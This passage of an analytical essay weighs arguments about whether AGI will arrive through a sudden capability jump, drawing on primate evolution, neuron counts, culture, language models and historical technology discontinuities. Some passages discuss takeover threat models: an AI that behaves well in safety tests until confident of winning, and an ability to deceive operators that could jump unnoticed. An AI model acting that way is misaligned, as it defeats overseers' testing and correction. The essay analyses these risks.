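Yudkowsky's main evidence for a core is our own species. The human and chimpanzee lineages split some six or seven million years ago, and natural selection could spread only a limited number of new genes through a population in that time. On the human side, it favoured brains that were good at chipping flint, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, but it never selected for understanding nuclear physics.

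People can do nuclear physics, as well as the chemistry and metallurgy that a reactor requires. Natural selection cannot have built a separate ability for each of these fields, because none of them existed when the human brain evolved. Yudkowsky infers that a modest number of changes to a chimpanzee-like brain made all of them possible together, so there is at least one case where a small change in a mind's design produces a large gain in capability.

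It is hard to say how modest the number of changes was. When geneticists published the chimpanzee genome in 2005, they counted about 35 million single-letter differences from ours, a little over 1 per cent of the letters they could compare. Most of these probably do nothing, and nobody knows how many of the rest matter for thinking. But Yudkowsky doesn't need an exact figure, because even several thousand useful changes would be far too few to equip a brain separately for every university subject.

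The argument gives us good reason to think that broad abilities can come from a compact change, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI developers will find one. They might first build systems that are narrower than people but still transform the economy, and find the compact change only after the world has adjusted to powerful AI. Yudkowsky does not rule this out, but he objects to treating it as the default because the one case we can examine went differently.

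### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution did not select for that kind of usefulness. Selection gradually changes the traits it favours, but other traits can change abruptly along the way. He says the same is true of human technology, where features nobody is working on change rapidly all the time. AI developers will work on usefulness directly, so it should rise more smoothly than it did among our ancestors.

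If this is right, according to AI Impacts, someone trying to produce human-like success could probably do it with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The result would have recognisably human abilities, though somewhat worse ones. Chimpanzees lack these abilities because their ancestors had little to gain from them.

Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano notes that the circumstances were different last time, then goes back to assuming smoothness without further evidence. He wants Christiano to work out how evolution's investment in brains turned into ability, and to show how the same relationship would produce a smooth curve when engineers make the investment. He concedes that people who aim for generality should see a somewhat different curve from evolution's. He already thought that GPT-3 and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, were more general in some ways than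 an animal at a similar stage, though less deep than a chimpanzee.

In his reply, Christiano explains how a large ability could appear without a long series of weaker versions. He does not explain why the same brain turned out to be good at so many unrelated subjects, and this breadth is the part of the argument that supports a core.

In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, Ngo drew a testable prediction from Christiano's reply. If evolution had simply neglected culture, there should be many species that would benefit immediately from the beginnings of culture, without bigger brains or better social skills. Around 100,000 years of moderate selection should then be enough to make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which is a short time compared with the millions of years since their ancestors and ours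 separated.

Nobody can run that experiment, but Russian geneticists have done something slightly similar. From 1959 they bred foxes only for tameness. When Brian Hare and colleagues tested the descendants in 2005, the tame kits followed a human's pointing finger as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary foxes. A useful social skill had appeared in under fifty years although nobody had selected for it. This makes Christiano's reply more plausible, but following a pointing finger is far simpler than building on the discoveries of earlier generations.

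### Is a human brain just a bigger one?

Charles Darwin thought that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind". Christiano takes a similar view of brains, guessing that the change from chimpanzee to human was mainly an increase in the number of neurons, especially in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception and planning. Yudkowsky thinks that the brain's design improved first, which then made extra brain tissue worthwhile.

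He supports this with the example of elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. If brain size were enough, an elephant could have become intelligent much more easily than a human, because it already has a large head and eats a great deal. Large dinosaurs could have done the same tens of millions of years earlier. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and that intelligence may not have helped dinosaurs much.

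Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimate the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving its tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. Their approximate figures are below. Those for chimpanzees and gorillas rely partly on extrapolation from other primates.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 6 billion | 1.7 billion |
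| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Elephants are a poor example for Yudkowsky. They have more neurons than we do, but nearly all of the extra ones are in the cerebellum, and their cortex has only about a third as many as ours. The number of neurons in a human brain is also about what one would predict for a primate brain of that size, which suggests that our brains are scaled-up primate brains.

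Yudkowsky also said that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. Herculano-Houzel's group reported in 2016 that the prefrontal cortex contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Researchers who measure volume instead of counting cells have found a larger difference between humans and other primates, so it is not settled whether the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large.

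Whales are a better example than elephants. In 2014 a Danish-led team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human. The team used a different counting method, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. Pilot whales are intelligent, and they have no hands and live in the sea, where fire is impossible. Still, the number of neurons cannot fully explain human success.

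Even if humans differ from chimpanzees only in degree, mostly because of brain size rather than some special design, a modest increase in scale could still have an enormous effect. The human cortex has perhaps two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and that increase came with the ability to do science. In machine learning it would be a small step, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as GPT-2.

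There were also intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*, which had a brain about two-thirds the size of ours and survived for well over a million years. Its handaxes changed very little in that time. A gradualist can point out that the leap from chimpanzees to humans looks large partly because the intermediate species died out. But *Homo erectus* also fits Yudkowsky's description of a precursor, since it had most of the equipment of a modern human but far less effect on the planet.

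### Culture and the long wait for farming

The oldest known fossils that many anthropologists assign to our species come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so our species lived by hunting and gathering for roughly 96 per cent of its history. The steam engine came only in the last tenth of one per cent. Brains may have changed somewhat in that time, but people took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which is far too close together for each group to have first needed the same new mutation. The physics and engineering in Yudkowsky's argument came later still. Genetic change may have made all of these possible at once, but they appeared at different times.

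Many anthropologists think that humans succeeded mainly because they accumulate culture, so that each generation learns what earlier ones worked out. Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success*, partly by describing what happens to intelligent people who lack the relevant cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people had long eaten, but they did not prepare it the traditional way, which removes most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Their general intelligence did not make up for this missing knowledge, and they grew weaker on full stomachs and died.

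Tests on young children fit this account. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees averaged about 68 per cent. On social tasks, which included copying a demonstrated solution, the children scored about 74 per cent and the chimpanzees about 36. Critics have noted that only the children interacted with members of their own species, which would inflate the social gap. Even so, the children had no general advantage at an age when they had only begun to learn from others.

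Ngo doubts that AI will repeat the human leap. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, he said he had found the comparison with humans fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He argued that part of the human leap came from a sharp cultural shift, which AI will not go through because developers train it on human culture from the start. He added that our ancestors had nobody to learn from, and that if another intelligent species had already had a culture, we would have picked it up from them and developed more gradually. AI can learn from humans, who can also do whatever parts of a job it can't yet manage.

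Yudkowsky agreed that culture was a threshold for humans, but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that complicated histories tend to contain thresholds, and that AI's future looks smooth only because nobody knows yet what will happen. He also said AI has advantages that humans lacked. An AI may be able to run on more and more hardware, whereas human brains can't be joined together, and he compared this to human communication "but squared". He accepted Ngo's point about people filling the gaps, but saw it as a reason to expect little economic growth before AGI. Companies would add the one thing that AI does well to a mostly human business, take the profit and go no further.

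Because culture contributed to human success, human history is weaker evidence for a sudden leap in individual intelligence. AI Impacts raises this point by asking whether humans beat apes through better individual minds or better groups. But chimpanzees have lived alongside people in laboratories and homes for decades without learning physics. Something in the human brain lets us absorb culture on this scale, and that mechanism could still be compact. The ability to learn from others may be the core of general intelligence. Language models have already absorbed a large part of our written culture, so they are the obvious place to look for such a core.

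### What language models tell us about a core

Someone who believed in a core of generality in 2008 might well have taken a modern language model for an example of it. Developers train one network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and it learns to translate, write programs and explain tax law without anyone designing a separate module for each. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3's breadth had refuted Hanson, who expected AI to advance through many specialised tools.

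Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view it had memorised an enormous number of overlapping patterns, whereas humans have fewer but understand them more deeply. He told Ngo that GPT-3's success was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of it and whose view seemed to him close to Christiano's. But it did not convince him that a much larger GPT would equal a human. Ngo asked what he would say if a later model could hold its own in an argument with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky answered that if the model had read the arguments elsewhere, this would not enable it to do science.

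Ngo thought this was a suspicious place for shallow methods to reach their limit. People of well below average intelligence already have whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. If AI could surpass them at research without having the core, it would be strange for it to stop just short of the best scientists, whose brains have practically the same design. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by guessing that shallow methods would fail before reaching even the less able people. He admitted that the range between ordinary and exceptional people had turned out to be wider than he once thought, since Go programs had taken a couple of years to cross it.

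AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. Its language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic checker scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions and repeats the process. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, took 49. The system relied heavily on its checker, and most sciences have no automatic checker. But a model that could only repeat its training text would have been unlikely to propose changes worth checking.

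Language models' abilities are also less even than the idea of a core would suggest. The models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers, and more slowly at work that involves the physical world. People who believe in the core can take this as a sign that the models don't have it yet. But if broad ability can come from an uneven collection of skills that grows a little with each model, AI may reach AGI without a core.

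If language models already have the core, it has not caused the jump that Yudkowsky expected. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, interested mainly specialists, which fits Christiano's expectation that generality would come early, in otherwise weak systems. Carl Shulman adds that it would be quite a coincidence for someone to discover a separate, much better mechanism just when larger versions of existing systems were becoming generally capable. But even if AGI came from scaling up something like GPT-3, Bensinger would expect a leap when the system first became able to reason well about messy physical situations.

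### Byrnes's argument for a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the most detailed recent case for an undiscovered core. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a scenario that had gone out of fashion, in which a small team with little computing power takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. In Liron and Byrnes (2025), *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, he argues that language models will plateau rather than make this jump, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent.

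His evidence that something better exists is the brain, particularly the cortex. The cortex has a similar structure throughout, even though some regions handle sight and others language. When neuroscientists rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, the ferrets learned to see with it. The genome also limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be. It holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it irrelevant to the brain, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses. Genes cannot specify each connection, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning.

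Byrnes infers that the cortex runs a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm, and that somebody will eventually discover it or something like it. He thinks the discovery would change AI suddenly, even if the AI didn't improve itself. A language model copies human writing, so even a poor one can produce passable text. But a system that had to work everything out for itself would be nearly useless until it was good at doing so, and by then it would be close to surpassing people. He guesses that between 0 and 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of a takeoff based on language models.

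The evidence from the brain supports the existence of such an algorithm more strongly than it supports a quick discovery, because a short design can take a long time to find. The core of a modern language model fits into a few hundred lines of code, yet it followed decades of work on neural networks, and researchers spent years learning how to train it at scale. Developers of a brain-like system might also need many rounds of adjustment before it worked well, and each round would give other people time to notice.

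Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His examples of such breakthroughs include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the hands. These show that people can overlook a good idea for decades, but neither had a large research industry looking for it, as AI now does. His best answer is that the industry is concentrating on language models, so the number of people working on the right approach may be small.

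His argument therefore depends heavily on whether language models plateau. They were still improving quickly in the autumn of 2026, more than a year after he wrote. If they reach AGI first, a brain-like algorithm would arrive in a world that already had powerful AI, and that AI might well discover it. If they stall, his argument becomes much stronger, because the next approach could start from a low level and quickly pass them.

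### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position for a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and attribute humanity's power over other species to its unusually general form of this ability. They decline to say when AI will surpass people, and consider the timing much harder to predict than the outcome.

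The book's main argument relies less on a core of generality than Yudkowsky's 2021 case did. It divides history into a time before any AI could defeat humanity and a time after. Engineers can test their safety methods only in the first period, on systems too weak to be fatal, but the methods have to work in the second, when engineers would have no chance to learn from a failure. Even perfectly smooth technical progress would cross this threshold in what an AI can do to the world, because some AI must be the first that could win.

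Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities but no longer argue for it properly. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, she argued, developers can learn from the weaker ones, and the final test will not be so different from those before it. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly criticized the book for assuming a discontinuity in places where gradual progress would give people time to respond.

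The critics are right that the size of the steps matters. Safety methods that work on one system are much more likely to work on a successor that is 5 per cent more capable than on one that thinks in a new way. But small steps would not remove the danger Yudkowsky described in 2021, of an AI that behaves well until it is confident of winning. Each system slightly too weak to win would pass its safety tests, and developers would wrongly conclude that the next one would be safe too.

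## How often other technologies have jumped, and whether that record applies to AI

People who expect a jump to AGI need a strong argument if technologies almost never jump, but no special explanation if they often do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the most thorough attempt to measure how often jumps happen. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and identifies ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate.

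### How the study worked

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and users of Facebook and Quora, and offered a bounty for more. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, and left around fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

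For each new record, they had to decide how fast the technology had been improving before it. They normally assumed either linear or exponential growth, and leaned towards exponential in unclear cases. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of schedule.

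By this method, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in a day has no discontinuity, because it has only returned to its old trend line. If AI stalled for ten years and caught up in a month, its progress would also count as gradual, even though it would feel sudden to people living through it.

The researchers ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. One of them then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough to make the jump a real departure from it, and if so, they called the jump robust. Only 14 of the 39 large jumps were robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because a single event can break several trends at once.

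| Year | Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
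| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
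| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor, YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust jump. But we can't treat this as the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that had. It calls its results a loose upper bound. Even that is approximate, because it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

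The answer also depends on whether we count jumps per year or the share of progress that came from jumps. The average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would give it about a 1 per cent chance of a jump in any given decade. But those jumps supplied 14 per cent of its total progress. If AI improves as much in the next ten years as it did in the previous sixty, the yearly rate will understate the chance of a jump, and the share of progress will be a better guide.

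In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low" and had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The study made Grace, its lead author, less of a gradualist. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but her team later found many in places where they had not been looking for them.

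### Why some technologies jumped and others did not

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump equals about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if we assume explosives had been improving exponentially, or about three million years if we assume they had been improving linearly.

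Grace lists several possible causes. The bomb used a source of energy that physicists had only just discovered, and it needed a minimum amount of material to work at all. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The first two causes come from the physics, so they fit the discontinuity view. The other two are closer to Christiano's explanation, in which a jump follows a sudden rise in investment.

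Nuclear weapons brought a jump in the damage a single aircraft could do. They were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up, although AI Impacts considers its evidence on cost weak. Conventional bombing could also already destroy a city in a night. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima. The increase in damage per aircraft mattered enormously once countries had hundreds of bombs, but in August 1945 the United States had used up its stock after dropping two.

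The Paris Gun made the altitude record jump for a much less impressive reason. The German army used it in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 42 kilometres, while a balloon had reached only about 7 kilometres in 1803. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city, but that was enough for the Germans, who wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The record jumped because someone finally wanted altitude enough to give up nearly everything else that makes a gun useful.

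The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the record-holding liner would average in 1909. If that aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not compete until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they had been getting faster for sixteen years.

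The *Great Eastern* may not have been a jump at all. She weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a larger one. But the estimate that she was 400 years early assumes that ships had been growing exponentially. The growth of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all large ships, had been accelerating and fitted a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. People who already expect acceleration, as many now do with AI, will find fewer discontinuities in the same data.

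Many famous inventions did not produce a jump of even ten years' progress. Penicillin is probably the most celebrated drug of the 20th century, and syphilis was one of its main uses, but AI Impacts found no such jump in American syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, also had no such jump, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results for image recognition.

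### Minor features and late arrivals

AI Impacts found that jumps were much more common in measures of a product's features than in measures of how well it does its main job. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but not the main point of the product. The amount of cotton that one person can clean in a day, by contrast, is close to the whole purpose of a cotton gin. The 16 measures of features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less certain ones, while the six measures of a main job had two in total, neither of them large.

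This supports Christiano, whose claim was always about measures that people care about and work to improve. Bigger samples would make the evidence stronger. At least 17 of the 73 discontinuities in product features come from two measures of British warships, and all 17 disappear if we use the steeper curve. The study also did not directly test his explanation that effort makes a trend smoother, which Grace lists among the questions she had not yet answered.

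Seven of the nine robust discontinuous events since 1900 happened by 1960, although the world has spent far more on research since then. We would expect this if crowded fields jump less, but nine events are too few to establish that they do.

Dangerous abilities in AI may also behave more like individual features of a technology than like its overall performance. Developers try to make systems useful and constantly measure their success, but few try to improve an AI's ability to deceive its operators. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't imply that this ability will grow smoothly. It could jump abruptly while the system's commercial value rises at the usual rate.

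A measure that improves smoothly may also be a poor guide to the abilities behind it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity may fall in a straight line on a graph, but nobody can tell how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess until developers train and test it. This is a fair objection to using a single technical score to predict when AI will become dangerous. It is less of a problem for direct measures of useful work, where the study found few jumps.

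Some of the largest jumps on the list happened because a new technology joined the trend late. Four of the ten events came from trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a technology doesn't count until it can make the whole crossing. With ballistic missiles, a jump was practically unavoidable. They coast for most of their flight, so they must reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, and aircraft were then crossing at a few hundred knots. Grace points out that someone who compared the progress of rockets and aeroplanes could have foreseen the jump.

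AI could arrive late in the same way. An AI might work a hundred times as fast as a person on a research project with a thousand steps, where a single mistake ruins the result. If it makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, it will finish correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent it will succeed 37 per cent of the time, and with 0.01 per cent it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. Its speed makes no difference while it is unreliable, just as the speed of early aeroplanes made no difference to people crossing the ocean. Once it is reliable enough, it can finish projects in weeks that took people years.

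AI Impacts considers a version of this argument, using self-driving cars as an example. A car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a human driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling might become much safer all at once. The group doubts that this will cause a large jump in AI generally, because one kind of process often replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare. New technology can also usually help people before it replaces them, as satellite navigation already does for drivers.

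In the research project example, people could check the AI's work and correct its mistakes, so they would benefit from some of its speed much earlier. An aeroplane in 1910 had no similar way of helping a ship across the Atlantic. Human checking would make the jump smaller but would not necessarily eliminate it. If a person has to check every step, the project can go no faster than the checking, so removing the checker would still speed it up a great deal.

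*Discontinuous paths*, a post about routes to superintelligence, describes a more extreme kind of late arrival. If an advanced civilisation had left its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby, we could get better at picking locks for years without getting any nanotechnology, then get all of it at once. Copying a human brain into a computer might be similar, because we would be copying a finished design rather than inventing one. The post describes it as strange that people also expect a jump from AI designed by humans, for entirely different reasons, and raises the question of whether this is a coincidence.

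A jump may also mean that faster progress is on the way. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. The temperature record for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the ceramic of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, AI progress may not return to its old pace after a jump.

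### From the record to a probability

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the AI Impacts study's bias towards discontinuous cases. He took 50 technologies that he considered a roughly random sample and judged whether each had ever made a big jump. He estimated that between four (8 per cent) and twelve (24 per cent) had. The twelve are aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA. For technologies that jump at some point, he estimated the chance of a jump at about 1 per cent a year.

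His sample is fairer than the one AI Impacts used, but his judgements are looser. He read about the history of each technology and decided whether a jump seemed plausible, instead of measuring how many years of progress the jump was worth. Some of the twelve look doubtful. He counted the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type invented in 1959 that made modern chips possible, but the number of calculations per dollar was rising at almost the same rate before and after 1959.

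Rohin Shah called 24 per cent a pretty reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he disputed several of the cases. He said that more people used petroleum after 1850 because a better product usually replaces a worse one, not because heating a home suddenly became easier, and that radar improved quickly during the war because governments put more effort into it. He accepted nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing as jumps, and leaned towards accepting rockets and aluminium. If only those five count, the share falls to 10 per cent, near the bottom of Sempere's range.

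Shah thought the figure should be much lower for AI. The discontinuity view requires a jump at about the point where AI reaches human level, not just somewhere in its history. The field is also more than sixty years old and receives a lot of effort, so he expects people have already found the easy improvements. The jump would also have to be far bigger than most of those on Sempere's list. Nobody can point to anything that should cause it, whereas he thinks physicists could have predicted the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight. He admits this last point may be hindsight.

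Shah started from 5 per cent because he had asked people to suppose, without an actual count, that one technology in twenty had made a jump with a large and immediate effect. He said his reasons together would push him far below 5 per cent if he ignored the possibility that his whole way of thinking about the problem was wrong.

Sempere's figures also imply a low chance of a jump in the decade when AI reaches human level, if that decade is like any other. A 24 per cent chance that a technology ever jumps, multiplied by a 1 per cent chance per year for those that do, gives about 2.4 per cent for a decade. The chance rises to 12 per cent if half of all AI progress happens in that decade and jumps are spread evenly over progress rather than over time. Both calculations assume that nothing about human-level intelligence itself makes a jump more likely, which Yudkowsky and Bensinger deny.

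Shah also mentioned a reason for a higher estimate, which is that even a jump of ordinary size could have an extraordinary effect in AI. The probability that AI will at some point be twenty years ahead of its trend therefore differs from the probability that the world will change overnight, and Shah was estimating something closer to the second. He gave a higher probability to a milder outcome, in which world output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years.

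### Whether bridges and ships are evidence about minds

Bensinger thinks all these estimates come from the wrong subject. He argued in September 2021 that physics doesn't depend on what people consider impactful. The first aeroplane was weak because of how flight works, and the first nuclear bomb was devastating because of how nuclear reactions work. He knows of no physical mechanism that could force every new invention to start out weak.

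He illustrated this with a forecasting problem. Suppose an alien tells somebody in 1800 that people will one day use entirely new physics to build bombs that can level cities. How likely is it that such a bomb will also set fire to the atmosphere or destroy the Earth? Bensinger thinks the answer depends on the physics of the bomb, and that records of the sizes of boats and buildings are almost irrelevant to it. He thinks a forecaster would be wrong to give a very low probability just because nothing as destructive had ever happened in the history of technology.

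Bensinger thinks people should forecast the effects of AGI the way the Manhattan Project's physicists assessed whether a bomb might ignite the air, a possibility Edward Teller raised in 1942. They used physics rather than a list of earlier inventions. They calculated how much energy reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release and how quickly the hot gas would lose it, and concluded that the fire could not sustain itself.

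But by 1942 the physicists had a good theory of the nucleus. The forecaster in 1800 had none, and nobody today has a comparable theory of intelligence. A careful person in 1800 might still have noticed that volcanoes and meteorites had released enormous amounts of energy without igniting the air. That is better evidence than the size of ships because it concerns the same atmosphere, though it would not rule out a reaction that no volcano or meteorite could start. Human beings are similarly relevant but incomplete evidence about AGI. They show that general intelligence can have huge effects, but not how abruptly developers will reach it.

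Bensinger agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but denied that it must therefore be only slightly better than the AI before it. If there is a year in which AI first becomes able to reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, he said, we should predict the effects from what we know about human scientific reasoning. He compared this to a customer in a bookshop, who has no reason to care what most shops sell.

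Shah accepted that every field has its own facts. But he suggested that if discoveries in dozens of unrelated fields hardly ever have an immediate effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. Without further information, we should expect that reason to apply to AI too. Christiano's account of crowded fields is one possible reason.

Shah defended starting from general statistics by imagining a random sentence generator that produces the claim that Alice, a real person somewhere in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. If we know nothing else about Alice, we should give this less than a 10 per cent chance. That estimate is right even though our only evidence for it is that most other people don't have hidden skeletons. We should raise it a little if we learn that Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every year.

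Bensinger and Shah both think that specific knowledge should replace general statistics when we have it. Bensinger thinks we have such knowledge about AI, comparable to knowing that Alice runs a haunted house, because one general intelligence, the human kind, has already taken over the world. Shah thinks our position is more like knowing only Alice's name. He doesn't see why human level should be a special point for AI, any more than ten metres was a special length for bridges. The human example is stronger evidence than a name but weaker than the haunted house, because it is a single case and people still dispute how sudden it was.

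Their practical disagreement was also smaller than the examples suggest. Bensinger said he would not be confused by someone who gave a world like Yudkowsky's a 25 per cent chance and thought Yudkowsky's own confidence was absurd. He objected to people who put the chance of AGI arriving without warning at around 5 per cent just because machine learning is a fairly efficient industry. Shah said that details of the technology could radically change his estimate, but that he hadn't seen any that should.

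Richard Ngo sympathised with Bensinger but thought he was undervaluing history. Ngo said we can learn about AI from past inventions in three ways. They may resemble AI directly, perhaps for deep reasons such as the laws of statistics, which apply in many fields. They are also evidence about human effort. If great leaps of insight are rare, people are more likely to reach AGI by a path that doesn't need one. And past inventions may reveal our biases as forecasters, such as a habit of exaggerating how much new technologies differ from old ones.

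Bensinger replied that none of this would have helped the forecaster in 1800. Even if people were more likely to find an easy route to the bomb than a hard one, nobody could infer from this how powerful the bomb would be by either route. He also thought it was hopeless to predict an explosion by weighing one possible bias against another. His reply is a good one about the power of a finished technology, but it is less convincing about the steps that lead to it. People do the research for AGI just as they did for bridges, and the dispute is largely about the size of those steps.

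AI Impacts' results partly support Ngo's point about bias. Penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin are famous as revolutions, but neither produced a clear jump. Grace suspected that how famous an invention is and whether it caused a jump are not very closely connected. But her team found many jumps that nobody had suggested. People evidently make both kinds of mistake about past technologies, so our intuitions about AGI may overestimate or underestimate the chance of a jump.

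### What would count as new physics for AI

Shah said that most of the disagreement comes down to whether AGI involves anything like the new physics behind the atomic bomb. Bensinger rejected this description of his view, because he was reasoning from a known example, humans, rather than from a mysterious discovery. In his version of the problem, an alien tells people in 1800 that the bomb will use processes like those in the Sun. Shah answered that this would help only someone who already knew the Sun was not an ordinary fire. He added that nobody would mention the Sun if the process were familiar, and he suspected that the phrase "processes like those in the human brain" has a similar effect on people thinking about AI.

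Scientists knew the Sun was not an ordinary fire long before they knew what powered it. By the middle of the 19th century they could calculate that a lump of coal as heavy as the Sun, burning as brightly, would last only about 5,000 years. Lord Kelvin then argued that the Sun got its heat by shrinking under its own gravity, which could keep it shining for tens of millions of years. But geologists thought the Earth was much older. So a physicist in 1890 could have suspected that an unknown and far richer source of energy existed, half a century before anyone built a nuclear bomb.

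The equivalent for AI would be strong evidence that improving present methods cannot produce something that human brains do. For example, larger models might keep doing better on exams without getting any better at forming useful new concepts in a science they haven't read about. If that continued through several large increases in data and computing power, it would be good reason to think that brains use some mechanism that AI lacks. Steven Byrnes expects language models to hit a limit of this kind. If models instead acquire the ability gradually, human intelligence will look more like a larger amount of what AI already has.

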